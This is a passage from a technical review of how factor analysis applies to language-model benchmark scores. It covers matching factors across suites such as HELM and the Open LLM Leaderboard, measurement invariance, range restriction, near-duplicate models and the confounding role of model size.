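This method also shows how many shared benchmarks a comparison needs. Three benchmarks have six possible orders, so even a perfect match has a p-value of at least 1/6 (0.17). Four have 24 orders, which lowers the minimum to 0.04. An analyst who uses target rotation has to repeat it after every shuffle, or the baseline will be too low.

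*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* permutes each column of scores separately, which destroys every correlation, and then repeats the factor analysis, rotation and comparison. This baseline accounts for any agreement that the rotation itself produces, but it is weak for benchmark suites because benchmark scores almost always correlate positively. Two suites could therefore match better than the shuffled data without sharing any specific factor.

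A convincing match between two factors should have a congruence coefficient above both the threshold and the chance baseline. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* points out that coefficients below 0.80 are often statistically significant, even for factors known to differ, so beating chance isn't enough.

The analyst also needs a margin of error. One can be estimated by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing models from each table with replacement, rerunning the whole analysis, and taking the middle 95% of the resulting coefficients. This range may be wide. Zhu bootstrapped individual loadings with 96 model configurations, after adjusting the scores for release date. The interval ran from 0.44 to 0.99 for GDPval, a test of professional work, and from 0.10 to 0.78 for τ²-Bench.

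### Suites that share models but no benchmarks

If the suites share no benchmarks, their loadings can't be compared directly. The analyst can instead extract factors from each suite separately, calculate factor scores for the models tested on both, and correlate the scores. If the factors match, "reasoning" in suite P should correlate more strongly with "reasoning" in suite Q than with "comprehension" in Q. If all the correlations are about equally high, they may only reflect which models are better overall.

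Measurement error lowers these correlations. If the true correlation between two factors is 0.95, but their scores have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the scores will correlate at about 0.81. The correlations are also less precise when the suites share fewer models. A correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.98 with ten shared models, and from 0.82 to 0.95 with 40. The correlations that Holm and colleagues found between Danish and English suites are imprecise for this reason.

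Ilić used the same approach within the Open LLM Leaderboard. In each trial, Ilić drew 20 tests at random, divided them into two batteries of ten and extracted a general factor from each battery. Over 100 trials with 1,232 models, the scores on the two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. Ilić concluded that the general factor is unique, meaning that different batteries measure the same one.

However, the batteries weren't very different. All but three of the 60 available tests were MMLU subjects, so a draw of 20 would include one non-MMLU test on average. About 29% of draws would include none, and those trials would compare MMLU with itself.

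The high correlation also follows from averaging. The tests in Ilić's main analysis correlated at 0.84 on average. Total scores on two random sets of ten such tests should correlate at about 0.98, because the quirks of individual tests mostly cancel out.

Splitting a suite at random can hide the fact that it has several factors. HELM's tasks correlate at 0.56 on average, so the totals of two random halves should correlate at about 0.94, even though HELM has distinct reasoning and language-modelling factors. Deliberately chosen groups of tasks can correlate much less. The total of GSM8K and MATH correlates at only 0.35 with the total of the three next-word prediction tasks, according to the correlations that Burnell and colleagues published. To find out whether two suites measure the same general factor, we should compare batteries that differ as much as real suites do.

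Ilić also checked the loadings by putting the same test into two otherwise different batteries. Over 100 trials, the test's two loadings correlated at 0.98. This is a better check than congruence because a correlation ignores the average level of the loadings. But the pool included the MMLU subjects that the main analysis had dropped because many models scored close to chance on them. Scores near chance are mostly noise and tend to have low loadings in any battery, so the high correlation may largely reflect the difference between noisy and reliable tests.

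### Measurement invariance in different groups of models

Two score tables sometimes contain the same benchmarks but different models, such as base models in one and instruction-tuned models in the other. Psychologists would then check for measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to its factor in the same way in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes invariance as necessary for valid comparisons between populations.

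For one benchmark, the relationship is

score = τ + λf + e

where f is the factor score, λ is the unstandardised loading, τ is the intercept (the expected score when f is 0) and e is the error. There are three common levels of invariance, which *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of messages about saving water and energy, sets out clearly:

- Configural invariance means that the same benchmarks belong to the same factors in both groups.
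- Metric invariance means that the loadings λ are also equal, so relationships between the factors and other variables are comparable.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts τ are equal too, so the groups' average factor scores are comparable.

Suppose the expected GSM8K score of a model with ability f is 40 + 12f for base models and 50 + 12f for instruction-tuned ones. The loadings are equal, so metric invariance holds. Scalar invariance fails because an instruction-tuned model scores 10 points higher than a base model of the same ability, perhaps because the tuning data included similar problems. If the expected score for instruction-tuned models were 40 + 4f, metric invariance would fail as well.

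The analyst runs the test by fitting the factor model to both groups at once, first with separate loadings and then with equal ones, and checking how much worse the fit becomes. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), which tested a questionnaire this way across genders and nationalities, accepted invariance if the CFI fell by no more than 0.010 and the RMSEA rose by no more than 0.015.

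The test for metric invariance has an advantage over congruence, which usually compares standardised loadings, because those depend on how varied the models are. If λ is 12 and the error has a standard deviation of 6, the standardised loading is 0.89 in a group where f has a standard deviation of 1. In a group with half that spread, it falls to 0.71, although λ and the error are unchanged. The test for metric invariance compares unstandardised loadings, which are 12 in both groups.

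None of the factor analyses in the previous section seems to include an invariance test between groups of models. HELM's 29 models are too few to split into groups. The leaderboards have enough entries, and comparing base with instruction-tuned models on version 1 would be a good first test.

### HELM's factors and the leaderboard's general factor

HELM and Ilić's leaderboard analysis share only MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. In the table below, the MMLU figure for Ilić is the average loading of 20 subjects, and the HELM loadings are as published. The last two columns give the correlations that the published figures imply between each benchmark and the factor.

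| | Ilić: general | HELM: comprehension loading | HELM: reasoning loading | HELM: correlation with comprehension | HELM: correlation with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| HellaSwag | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.04 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.57 | −0.15 | 1.03 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Congruence with Ilić | | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Neither HELM factor matches the general factor when compared by loadings, but comprehension is "equal" to it when compared by correlations. The results differ because HELM's factors correlate with each other, so a loading measures how much a benchmark depends on one factor with the others held constant. Ilić extracted only one factor, so those loadings are also correlations, and the last two columns are the fairer comparison. But those columns contain only positive numbers, which makes high congruence easy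 to reach.

Three benchmarks are too few to establish whether the two suites give the same factors. If we shuffle the labels, the 0.81 for comprehension is the highest of the six possible values, and the 0.66 for reasoning is the lowest. This suggests that comprehension is the better match, but its p-value is still 0.17 (one in six).

The correlations between the three benchmarks are more informative. In HELM, MMLU correlates at 0.64 with HellaSwag and at 0.74 with TruthfulQA, but HellaSwag and TruthfulQA correlate at only 0.30. That is too weak for one factor to explain all three correlations, because MMLU's loading would have to be √(0.64 × 0.74 / 0.30), or 1.26, and a standardized loading can't exceed 1. With MMLU held constant, the correlation between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA is −0.34.

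*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found the same pattern in a separate analysis of leaderboard scores, where it fitted a single factor and had to add a negative link between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. The paper suggests that vaguely defined common sense may conflict with factual accuracy, since TruthfulQA is designed to catch plausible mistakes. With 29 models, the confidence interval for HELM's −0.34 runs from −0.63 to 0.04, so the agreement could be due to chance. Still, the same specific link appears in both analyses, and a high average loading can't explain it.

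### Comprehension as HELM's general factor

There is another reason to pair HELM's comprehension factor with a general factor. Comprehension correlates at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning, while language modelling and reasoning correlate at 0.22. If one second-order factor explains these three correlations, its loadings are:

- comprehension: √(0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22) = 1.00
- reasoning: √(0.51 × 0.22 / 0.43) = 0.51
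- language modelling: √(0.43 × 0.22 / 0.51) = 0.43

A loading of 1.00 means that comprehension and the second-order factor are practically the same. Reasoning and language modelling correlate at 0.22, which is the product of their correlations with comprehension (0.43 × 0.51), as expected if comprehension were all they had in common. HELM's solution seems to have three separate abilities and no general factor, but it could equally be one general factor and two narrower ones.

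This result is fragile. The confidence interval for the correlation of 0.22 runs from −0.14 to 0.53. Comprehension's loading on the second-order factor would be 0.86 if that correlation were 0.30, and 1.48, which is impossible, if it were 0.10. Three correlations also determine three loadings exactly, so the fit of the second-order model can't be tested. A different oblique rotation could also change the correlations.

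HELM's comprehension factor could easily represent overall competence, since its tasks are a mixture of summaries, questions about passages, factual recall and film reviews. Kearns also suspected that the factor was HELM's version of the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's 2024 leaderboard study, because both might track model size.

### The remaining factors compared by content

The other factors share too few benchmarks, or too few published loadings, for a full numerical comparison.

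| Factor | Closest counterparts | Do they match? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General language understanding | Factor 1 of Maimon and colleagues; Ilić's GLUE factor | Possibly |
| Reading | HELM comprehension; document reading in Maimon and colleagues; knowledge and reading in Ilić and Gignac | Partly |
| Mathematics | HELM reasoning; the second components of Ruan and colleagues and Krakauer | Not as a single factor |
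| Truthfulness | Factor 4 of Maimon and colleagues; Ilić's rejected second factor | Too few benchmarks |
| Language modelling | HELM only | Untested |
| Programming | The third component of Ruan and colleagues | Untested |
| Professional and agentic work | Zhu's exploratory solution | Untested |

Seven GLUE tasks appear both in Ilić's GLUE analysis and in the collection of Maimon and colleagues. Five of them have published loadings on Maimon and colleagues' factor 1, all between 0.81 and 0.86. The other two, QNLI and RTE, load so strongly on factor 2 that their loadings on factor 1 can't exceed 0.39 and 0.46. The congruence between factor 1 and Ilić's general factor is 0.84 if those two loadings are zero and 0.96 if they are at these limits. This is weak evidence that the factors match, because Ilić's loadings on these tasks are all between 0.78 and 0.98, so any fairly even set of loadings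 would have high congruence with them.

On XSUM, CNN/DailyMail and QuAC, HELM's comprehension factor and the document-reading factor of Maimon and colleagues have a congruence of 0.99. This figure is misleading because it covers only the tasks that load highly on both factors. The two collections share four other comprehension tasks, which load mainly on other factors in Maimon and colleagues' larger collection. With all seven tasks, the congruence would be 0.64 if those four have no loading on document reading, and 0.98 if their loadings are as high as the published figures allow. Researchers should choose the tasks for a comparison before looking at the loadings.

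The second factor in Ilić and Gignac's analysis combines reading with knowledge, as HELM's comprehension factor does. But they defined it as uncorrelated with the general factor, whereas HELM's comprehension factor may be the general factor, so a model that scores high on one need not score high on the other.

The mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH correlate at 0.96 in HELM, and both load on its reasoning factor. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 newer models, they are at opposite ends of the second component, with GSM8K and HumanEval on one side and MATH and GPQA on the other. The most likely explanation is that strong models had nearly reached the maximum score on GSM8K and HumanEval while they were still improving on the harder MATH and GPQA. In HELM, both mathematics benchmarks were hard for almost all the models.

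Inconsistent names add to the confusion. The "reasoning" component of Ruan and colleagues emphasises GSM8K and HumanEval, the only mathematics and coding tests in their list. Krakauer calls the same pair "execution" and reserves "reasoning" for MATH and GPQA. Matching the two "reasoning" components by name would pair opposite ends of what may be the same contrast.

The truthfulness factor of Maimon and colleagues depends mainly on TruthfulQA and bAbI. In HELM, TruthfulQA correlates at 0.57 with bAbI but at 0.92 with GSM8K, so TruthfulQA and bAbI would not form a factor there. Maimon and colleagues also used a version of TruthfulQA in which models write their own answers, while Ilić's leaderboard data used a multiple-choice version.

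The language modelling and programming factors remain untested because no other suite here scores next-word prediction and the observational-scaling dataset has only one programming test. HELM's grammar test, BLiMP, appears in the larger collection and loads at 0.57 on the entailment and bias factor there, but one test isn't enough to establish a match.

Zhu's newer data contain a possible factor for professional and agentic work that the older suites could not have revealed. After adjusting for release date and extracting three factors, Zhu found that four benchmarks of professional work and tool use loaded on the same factor, with loadings of 1.01 for Terminal-Bench, 0.84 for GDPval, 0.54 for τ³-Banking and 0.50 for τ²-Bench. Parallel analysis supported only one factor in these data, and Zhu presents the pattern as exploratory. Testing this would require a second suite with at least three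 benchmarks of this kind, preferably with different tools and graders from those Artificial Analysis used.

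## How the choice of models changes the factors

Two suites rarely test the same models, so even a second suite with enough agentic benchmarks would not control for this difference. HELM's 29 models date from 2020 to early 2023, the Open LLM Leaderboard has only open models, and Zhu's table covers the strongest systems of 2026. Correlations between benchmarks depend on which models are in the table, so the factors can change even if the benchmarks, software and method stay the same.

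### Opposite correlations between the same two benchmarks

The correlation between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores depends on the model family. In the scores that Ruan and colleagues published, it is −0.99 across seven Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and 0.96 across seven Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Pooling the 14 models gives a correlation of 0.44, which doesn't describe either family.

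The negative correlation may arise because a model that gets better at imitating web text also gets better at repeating the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for. The Qwen1.5 models are newer and had at least eight times as much training data. Whatever the reason, larger models in that family do better on both tests. A factor analysis of Pythia models alone would put the two benchmarks at opposite ends of a factor, while an analysis of Qwen1.5 models alone would put them at the same end.

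The same thing happens on a larger scale in version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.50 between MATH and MuSR across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a subset of 188. The subset contained every model with public scores for each subtask, so it over-represented well-known models, and 161 of the 188 had at least 14 billion parameters. Some pairs of benchmarks are much less sensitive to the choice of models. The correlation between BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) and MMLU-Pro was between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subpopulations it tested.

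### Range restriction

Even if a benchmark relates to ability in exactly the same way in two groups of models, its correlation with ability will be lower in the group where ability varies less. Psychologists call this range restriction. If r is the correlation in the full group and u is the spread of ability in the narrower group as a fraction of the original spread, the new correlation is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

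If the correlation is 0.8 and the spread in ability is halved, the new correlation is 0.4 / √(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.55. It falls because the benchmark's errors stay the same size while the differences in ability shrink.

The effect on a factor analysis is larger because both benchmarks in a pair are affected. The table below is for ten hypothetical benchmarks that all load at 0.8 on one factor in the original group.

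| Spread of ability | Loading of each benchmark | Correlation between two benchmarks | Variance explained by the first component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 0.55 | 0.31 | 38% |
| Original | 0.80 | 0.64 | 68% |
| Double | 0.94 | 0.88 | 89% |

In the earlier side-by-side comparison, the largest dimension explained between 58% and 85% of the variance. Differences in the spread of ability among the models could produce a gap that large on their own. If the general factor looks weaker in one suite than in another, the analyst should therefore compare the spread of ability in the two tables before attributing the difference to the benchmarks.

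The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and errors of the same size in both groups. It can be very inaccurate when many models score near chance or near the maximum. A test of measurement invariance, which compares unstandardised loadings, avoids much of the problem.

### Pooling small and large models, or several generations

Pooling very different models has the opposite effect. Suppose a table contains equally many tiny and huge models, and no two benchmarks correlate at all within either group. If the huge models score d standard deviations higher on every benchmark, measured by the spread within each group, the correlation between any two benchmarks in the pooled table is

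r = d² / (d² + 4)

If the gap between tiny and huge models is two standard deviations on each benchmark, the correlation between benchmarks is 0.5. If the gap is four, the correlation is 0.8. With ten benchmarks, the larger gap would produce a first component that explains 82% of the variance, about as much as in the observational-scaling dataset, even though the component would only separate tiny models from huge ones.

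Real tables are less extreme, but many cover a very wide range of models. The base models in the observational-scaling dataset have between 70 million and 180 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, the smallest model scores 27% and Llama 2 70B scores 87%. Almost any two tests will correlate across a range that wide if larger models do better on both.

Pooling several generations of models also strengthens the correlations between benchmarks. Each generation has more data and better training methods than the last, so scores on different benchmarks rise together over the years. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering long periods with sparse data will correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

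The choice of models affects some of the highest published correlations. In its collection, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If every pair had these correlations, a general factor would account for about 68% of the variance, and category factors would add only about 11%. But some of the 68% reflects the improvement of models over time, and some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

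A difference between model generations can also produce a factor. In SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Sha and Zhao found that the second component separated pre-2025 agents from later ones almost perfectly. They attribute this to a change in how agents navigate a code repository. An analyst who looked only at the tasks might have named the component after a skill.

### Near-duplicates and the effective sample size

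Thousands of entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tunes, which are existing models with further training, or merges, which average the parameters of several models. These entries are not independent observations. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models derived from Qwen2.5-7B. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), the results of lightly fine-tuned versions of one base model correlated at about 0.90 with each other and nearly as strongly with the base model's results. The paper calls this the near-clone case.

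If a table of n models consists of families with m members each, the effective sample size for estimating a correlation is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ²]

where ρ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between families. For example, 1,000 entries might form 50 families of 20. If 80% of the variance is between families, those 1,000 entries are worth about 76 independent models. Parallel analysis with 1,000 rows would then set its threshold too low and tend to keep too many factors.

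A base model with 143 near-duplicate descendants also influences the correlations far more than one with two, so the factors partly describe the models hobbyists like to fine-tune. Differences within a large family can form a factor too. If half of the 143 had extra training on mathematics, their mathematics scores would rise together, even if mathematics is not a separate ability in other models.

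Removing near-duplicates can also strengthen the general factor. When Zhu combined each base model's different reasoning settings into one row, the first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, although the number of complete rows fell only from 96 to 89. The share is too unstable to compare between suites, since this small change moved it by almost 16 points.

Grouping models into families is difficult. According to *modelDNA* (2026), Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and an earlier survey had found no documented parentage for more than 60% of its models. The paper describes software that infers a model's ancestry from samples of its parameters. A merged model can belong to several families, so an analyst needs a rule for merges. The simplest is to leave them out.

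### Three filtered samples from one leaderboard

Ilić and Gignac made the most careful attempt to remove near-duplicates. They started with 3,862 models from version 1 of the leaderboard and produced three samples.

| Sample | How they made it | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | A clustering program removed models that were slight variations of one another (leaving 2,680); they then dropped 264 that had disappeared from the site and one duplicate entry | 2,415 |
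| Second | From the first sample, they removed 816 models that looked too similar, judging by name and number of parameters | 1,599 |
| Third | From the first sample, they removed models with the same number of parameters and names within 20 single-character edits of each other | 591 |

The results were very similar in all three. This is useful evidence that the most obvious copies did not create the general factor.

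It is weaker evidence about models that are less obviously related, because names don't reliably show which models share a origin. Two fine-tunes of the same base model can have long, completely different names, and both would pass the third filter. Taken literally, the filter would also treat two unrelated models as duplicates if they had the same number of parameters and names of 20 characters or fewer. The median model in the third sample has 7.24 billion parameters, exactly the size of Mistral 7B, which suggests that many models derived from Mistral 7B remained in the sample.

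The three samples also can't show whether the factors hold in a different population. Both smaller samples are subsets of the first, and all three used the same tests and testing software. Only ten models in the smallest sample had more than 80 billion parameters. If the general factor depended on something about the open models of early 2024, such as their reliance on a few base models, the factor would appear in all three samples. Checking this would require scores on the same tests from closed models or models from another period.

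### HELM's outlying models

In HELM, a few models may determine each factor. The last column of the next table gives the share of variance in factor scores that comes from the most extreme models, calculated from the scores Burnell and colleagues published.

| Factor | Most extreme models | Factor scores | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | InstructGPT davinci-003 and davinci-002 | 3.58, 3.11 | 78% |
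| Language modelling | InstructGPT ada | −4.00 | 56% |
| Comprehension | Cohere small, GPT-3 ada, InstructGPT ada | −2.26, −2.22, −2.02 | 49% |

(In 29 scores from a normal distribution, the most extreme one would typically account for less than a fifth of the variance.)

The reasoning factor is the most doubtful because two models score far above the other 27, none of which scores above 1.04. The two are successive versions from one developer, so they are hardly independent. They are about 8.5 standard deviations above the rest, measured by the spread among the other 27. If two models stood that far above the others on two otherwise unrelated benchmarks, the benchmarks would still correlate at about 0.83. That is also the correlation in HELM between GSM8K and the version of the synthetic reasoning test written in words. A correlation of this size could therefore reflect a skill that varies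 across all 29 models, or only the gap between two models and the rest.

Refitting the factors without the two davinci models would help distinguish these explanations, and it is possible because Burnell and colleagues published their data and code. The analyst would first have to drop several tasks, because standard maximum-likelihood software needs more models than tasks and only 27 models would remain for 27 tasks. If GSM8K, MATH and the synthetic reasoning tests still formed a factor, the case for a reasoning ability in HELM would be much stronger. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because no other model scores above 16% on GSM8K and the test may be too hard to measure differences between them.

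The language-modelling factor needs a similar check. Burnell and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's ada and babbage models were too small to fine-tune without damaging what they had already learned. If so, part of this factor may reflect that damage. These are also two of only eight instruction-tuned models among the 29, so they contribute to the negative correlation between instruction tuning and language modelling.

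HELM's sample is also less varied than its size suggests. The 29 models come from eight developers, and OpenAI and Cohere made 17 of them. Burnell and colleagues propose enlarging the sample by testing altered versions of existing models. That would add models quickly, but many of them would be near-duplicates.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Ruan and colleagues repeated their component analysis on instruction-tuned models and described the patterns as similar to those in base models. The first three components explained about 98.6% of the variance for instruction-tuned models, compared with about 97% for base models.

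Of the 27 models in the second table, 20 come from families in the first. Vicuna, Koala and Guanaco, for example, are all fine-tunes of Llama models. These 20 can show that the components persist after instruction tuning, but they are not an independent sample of models. The other seven are three versions of GPT, three of Claude and one DeepSeek model.

The two percentages don't measure how similar the components are either. The second analysis left out XWinograd, and three components will usually explain a larger share of the variance in seven benchmarks than in eight. A congruence coefficient for each component, based on the seven shared benchmarks, would be a better test.

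### Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component

A factor can also depend on which developers' models are included. In its component analysis of recent benchmarks, Epoch AI found a general component that explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second component was borderline significant by parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise.

The second component has positive weights on The Agent Company (office tasks), OSWorld and OSUniverse (operating a computer) and a test based on the factory-building game Factorio. Its largest negative weights are on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models from Anthropic and the five that score lowest are all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

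*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses essentially the same data, describes this profile as strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. "Agentic" would fit the published weights better, because most of the tests with high positive weights involve operating software or completing office tasks rather than writing code.

This component may appear because agentic skill is separate from vision and mathematics, in which case other developers' models should also differ in this way. Or it may only reflect that Anthropic concentrated on some skills and OpenAI on others. One test is to repeat the analysis without the Claude models and see if the component disappears, which would mean it described one developer's priorities.

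Epoch AI estimated a model's missing scores from the five models most similar to it, which may also have strengthened the component. The models most similar to a Claude model were probably often other Claude models, so the estimates would make a developer's models look more alike than they are.

Epoch AI discusses two possible explanations for the general component. A single underlying ability may make a model better at everything, or there may be many separate abilities that developers all work on because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in either case. Epoch AI considers "Claudiness" slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the second explanation is right, the general factor could weaken as soon as developers started to specialise.

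### What happened to the general factor over time

Krakauer argues that this has already happened. Krakauer's table lists 39 models from 2019 to 2025, and 19 of them have scores on all five core benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA). The table below gives the first component's share of the variance in scores on these five benchmarks.

| Models included | Number of models | First component |
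| --- | --- | --- |
| All, 2023 onwards | 19 | 90% |
| All, after removing the time trend | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

To remove the time trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below it. Release date alone accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA) of the variance. After the trend was removed, all ten correlations were still positive and parallel analysis kept one component. A general factor therefore remains, although part of its original size came from pooling models from several years of progress.

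Zhu's more recent data give a similar but less certain result. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of about 33 points to an increase of about 5.

The fall from 92% to 77% between the two periods is less convincing. Krakauer attributes it to real divergence between models, as developers turned to different architectures, reasoning methods and tools. But each figure comes from seven models. The figures imply average correlations of 0.90 and 0.71. With seven models, a single correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.99, and a single correlation of 0.71 has one of −0.09 to 0.95.

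Range restriction could also explain the fall. By the same reasoning as the formula above, the average correlation would drop from 0.90 to 0.71 if the spread of ability shrank to about 52% of its earlier size. The first period includes the weakest of the 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, as well as GPT-4. By the second period, average scores had risen from 59% to 80%, which leaves less room for differences. Krakauer rules out the time trend as an explanation because each period is short, but the spread of ability could still differ between the two periods.

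Krakauer also notes that the figure for the second period equals the one with the time trend removed, and takes this to confirm that both measure the same thing. But the first period is also fairly short, and its figure is 92%. With samples this small, the match may be a coincidence.

For models released after September 2024, Krakauer reports that the first component explains only 64% of the variance on four benchmarks, and that a possible second factor separates reasoning models from the rest. However, this result comes from only four models, too few for parallel analysis. In all seven analyses where Krakauer could apply parallel analysis, it retained only the first component. The general factor clearly grew stronger with the shared trend of improvement, but it is still uncertain whether it has since weakened.

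### Checks to run on any set of models

The first check is to repeat the whole analysis with one model family left out at a time, which takes 21 repeats in the observational-scaling dataset. The analyst should report the family whose removal changes the factors most, as well as the average change. It also helps to leave out related families together. Fourteen of the 77 base models belong to four families built for code, and Ruan and colleagues' programming component may depend on them. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B scores 48% on HumanEval and 53% on HellaSwag, while Llama 2 70B scores 30% and 87%. If the component disappears without the code families, it mostly separates specialised models from general ones.

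Leaving out single models is easier but less informative, because closely related models stay in the table. Krakauer removed each of the 19 models in turn. The first component never rotated by more than 5.6 degrees, and removing DeepSeek V3 changed it the most. The benchmarks' weights were nearly equal to begin with, so a small rotation was likely whichever model was removed.

The second check is to resample by family. An ordinary bootstrap draws individual models, so it treats 20 fine-tunes of one base model as 20 independent observations and makes the results look too precise. A family bootstrap works as follows:

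1. Assign every model to one family, and leave out merges with several parents.
2. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original table.
3. Include all the models from each family drawn, counting a family twice if it came up twice.
4. Repeat the factor analysis and compare the result with the original factors.
5. Do this 1,000 times and report the middle 95% of the coefficients.

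With only eight developers, as in HELM, the range will probably be very wide because there is so little independent evidence. A second version of the check draws one model from each family each time, so large families don't dominate.

Random subsampling is not a substitute for removing whole model families. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which reports a general creativity factor for 83 models, drew 60 of them at random 500 times and found that the factor was stable. But a family of five models would be completely absent from only about one draw in 860, so the test can hardly show whether the factor depends on any one family.

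Next, the analyst should split the models by date and compare the factors in the older and newer halves. For fine-tuned models, the release date of the base model is more informative than the upload date. The two halves should have a similar spread of ability, or the newer half may seem to have a weaker general factor only because its models are closer in ability. If the spreads differ, the analyst can match them by sampling models from the wider half.

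A split by ability should not use the total of the scores being analysed, because this can lower the correlations between them. If six equally variable scores add up to the same total for every model, their average correlation must be −0.2. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard's models by overall score and analysed them in groups of 500. Their measure, effective dimensionality, is 1 when a single component explains all the variance and higher when the variance is spread across several. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among those in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

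Sha and Zhao conclude that scores become more positively correlated as models improve, up to the last group. Their measure can't establish this, because it ignores the sign of the correlations. Within a group of models with nearly equal totals, a low value of the measure could equally mean that one strong trade-off dominates, such as models that follow instructions better being worse at mathematics. Grouping models by their scores on a benchmark outside the analysis would reduce this problem, and the analyst should publish each group's correlations so that readers can see their signs.

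## Separating capability factors from model size and shared base models

Pooling small and large models can produce a general factor by itself, so finding one in two suites may show only that both suites were run on models of very different sizes. Likewise, two narrower factors, such as "reasoning" factors, may agree only because both correlate with model size.

Size usually means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is a broader measure because it also depends on how much text the model was trained on.

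### How closely the factors follow size

Two of the earlier factor analyses correlated their factor scores with parameter counts.

| Suite | Factor | Correlation with size | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM | Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.46 to 0.85 |
| HELM | Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.19 to 0.73 |
| HELM | Language modelling | 0.49 | 0.16 to 0.72 |
| Open LLM version 1 | General | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.59 |
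| Open LLM version 1 | Knowledge and reading | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.18 |

The two suites' figures are not directly comparable, because Burnell and colleagues used the logarithm of the parameter count for HELM, while Ilić and Gignac used the count itself. On the leaderboard, the general factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and then climbed slowly, so a straight line fits it badly. The rank correlations, which are the same with or without the logarithm, are higher, at 0.62 for the general factor and 0.42 for knowledge and reading.

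Burnell and colleagues conclude that model size matters more for comprehension than for the other two HELM factors, but the evidence for this is weak. A test that allows for the correlations between the factors gives p-values of about 0.17 and 0.18 for the two differences. Burnell and colleagues also found no clear relationship between any factor and the amount of training text, but that amount hardly varied. Where known, it ranged from 180 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

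Model size explains only part of the differences in capability. Even a correlation of 0.70 leaves about half of the variance unexplained, and HELM includes models of equal size with very different scores. For example, GPT-3 davinci and InstructGPT davinci-003 both have 175 billion parameters, but their reasoning scores are −0.02 and 3.58.

Model size seems to account for much of the correlation among the HELM factors. The last column of the next table shows partial correlations controlling for log size, calculated from the published correlations.

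| Pair of HELM factors | Correlation | With size held constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Reasoning and language modelling | 0.22 | −0.04 |

If HELM has a general factor above these three, a large part of it could therefore reflect differences in model size. The result is very uncertain with 29 models, and the interval for the estimate of 0.25 runs from −0.14 to 0.57.

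### A separate line for each model family

Ruan and colleagues related their components to training compute, which they estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Within each model family, such as the Llama 2 models, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. Their equation for model m in family f is

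S ≈ θ log(C) + ν

where S is the model's position on the component, C is its compute, and θ and ν are constants for the family. The slope θ is how much the family gains from extra compute, and ν sets its starting level. Both differ between families, so no single line fits all the models. One family may need far more compute than another to reach the same position.

Ruan and colleagues wanted a measure of scale that works across model families, including closed models whose compute is unknown, and they used the components for this purpose. They therefore did not see the components' link to scale as a flaw.

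The family constants also affect any attempt to remove the effect of size from a score table. Fitting one line through all the models removes the average effect of size but leaves the differences between families. If one family has better training data and so does better on every benchmark than its size would predict, the residuals will still correlate across benchmarks. A factor analysis of those residuals would then find a general factor for how well developers trained their models.

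### Kearns's model with size built in

Kearns made the strongest case that the general factor is a proxy for model size. The thesis starts from the five-factor analysis of 4,395 leaderboard models described earlier. The largest factor explained 72% of the common variance and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks.

Kearns then fitted what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model. In this model, each factor depends on the logarithm of the parameter count plus a remainder, and the factors determine the scores. In ordinary factor analysis, by contrast, the factors have no causes within the model. Kearns also applied the logit transform to the scores. The largest factor's share fell to 41%, and Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had been "illusory" and that Ilić and Gignac's general factor was best explained the same way.

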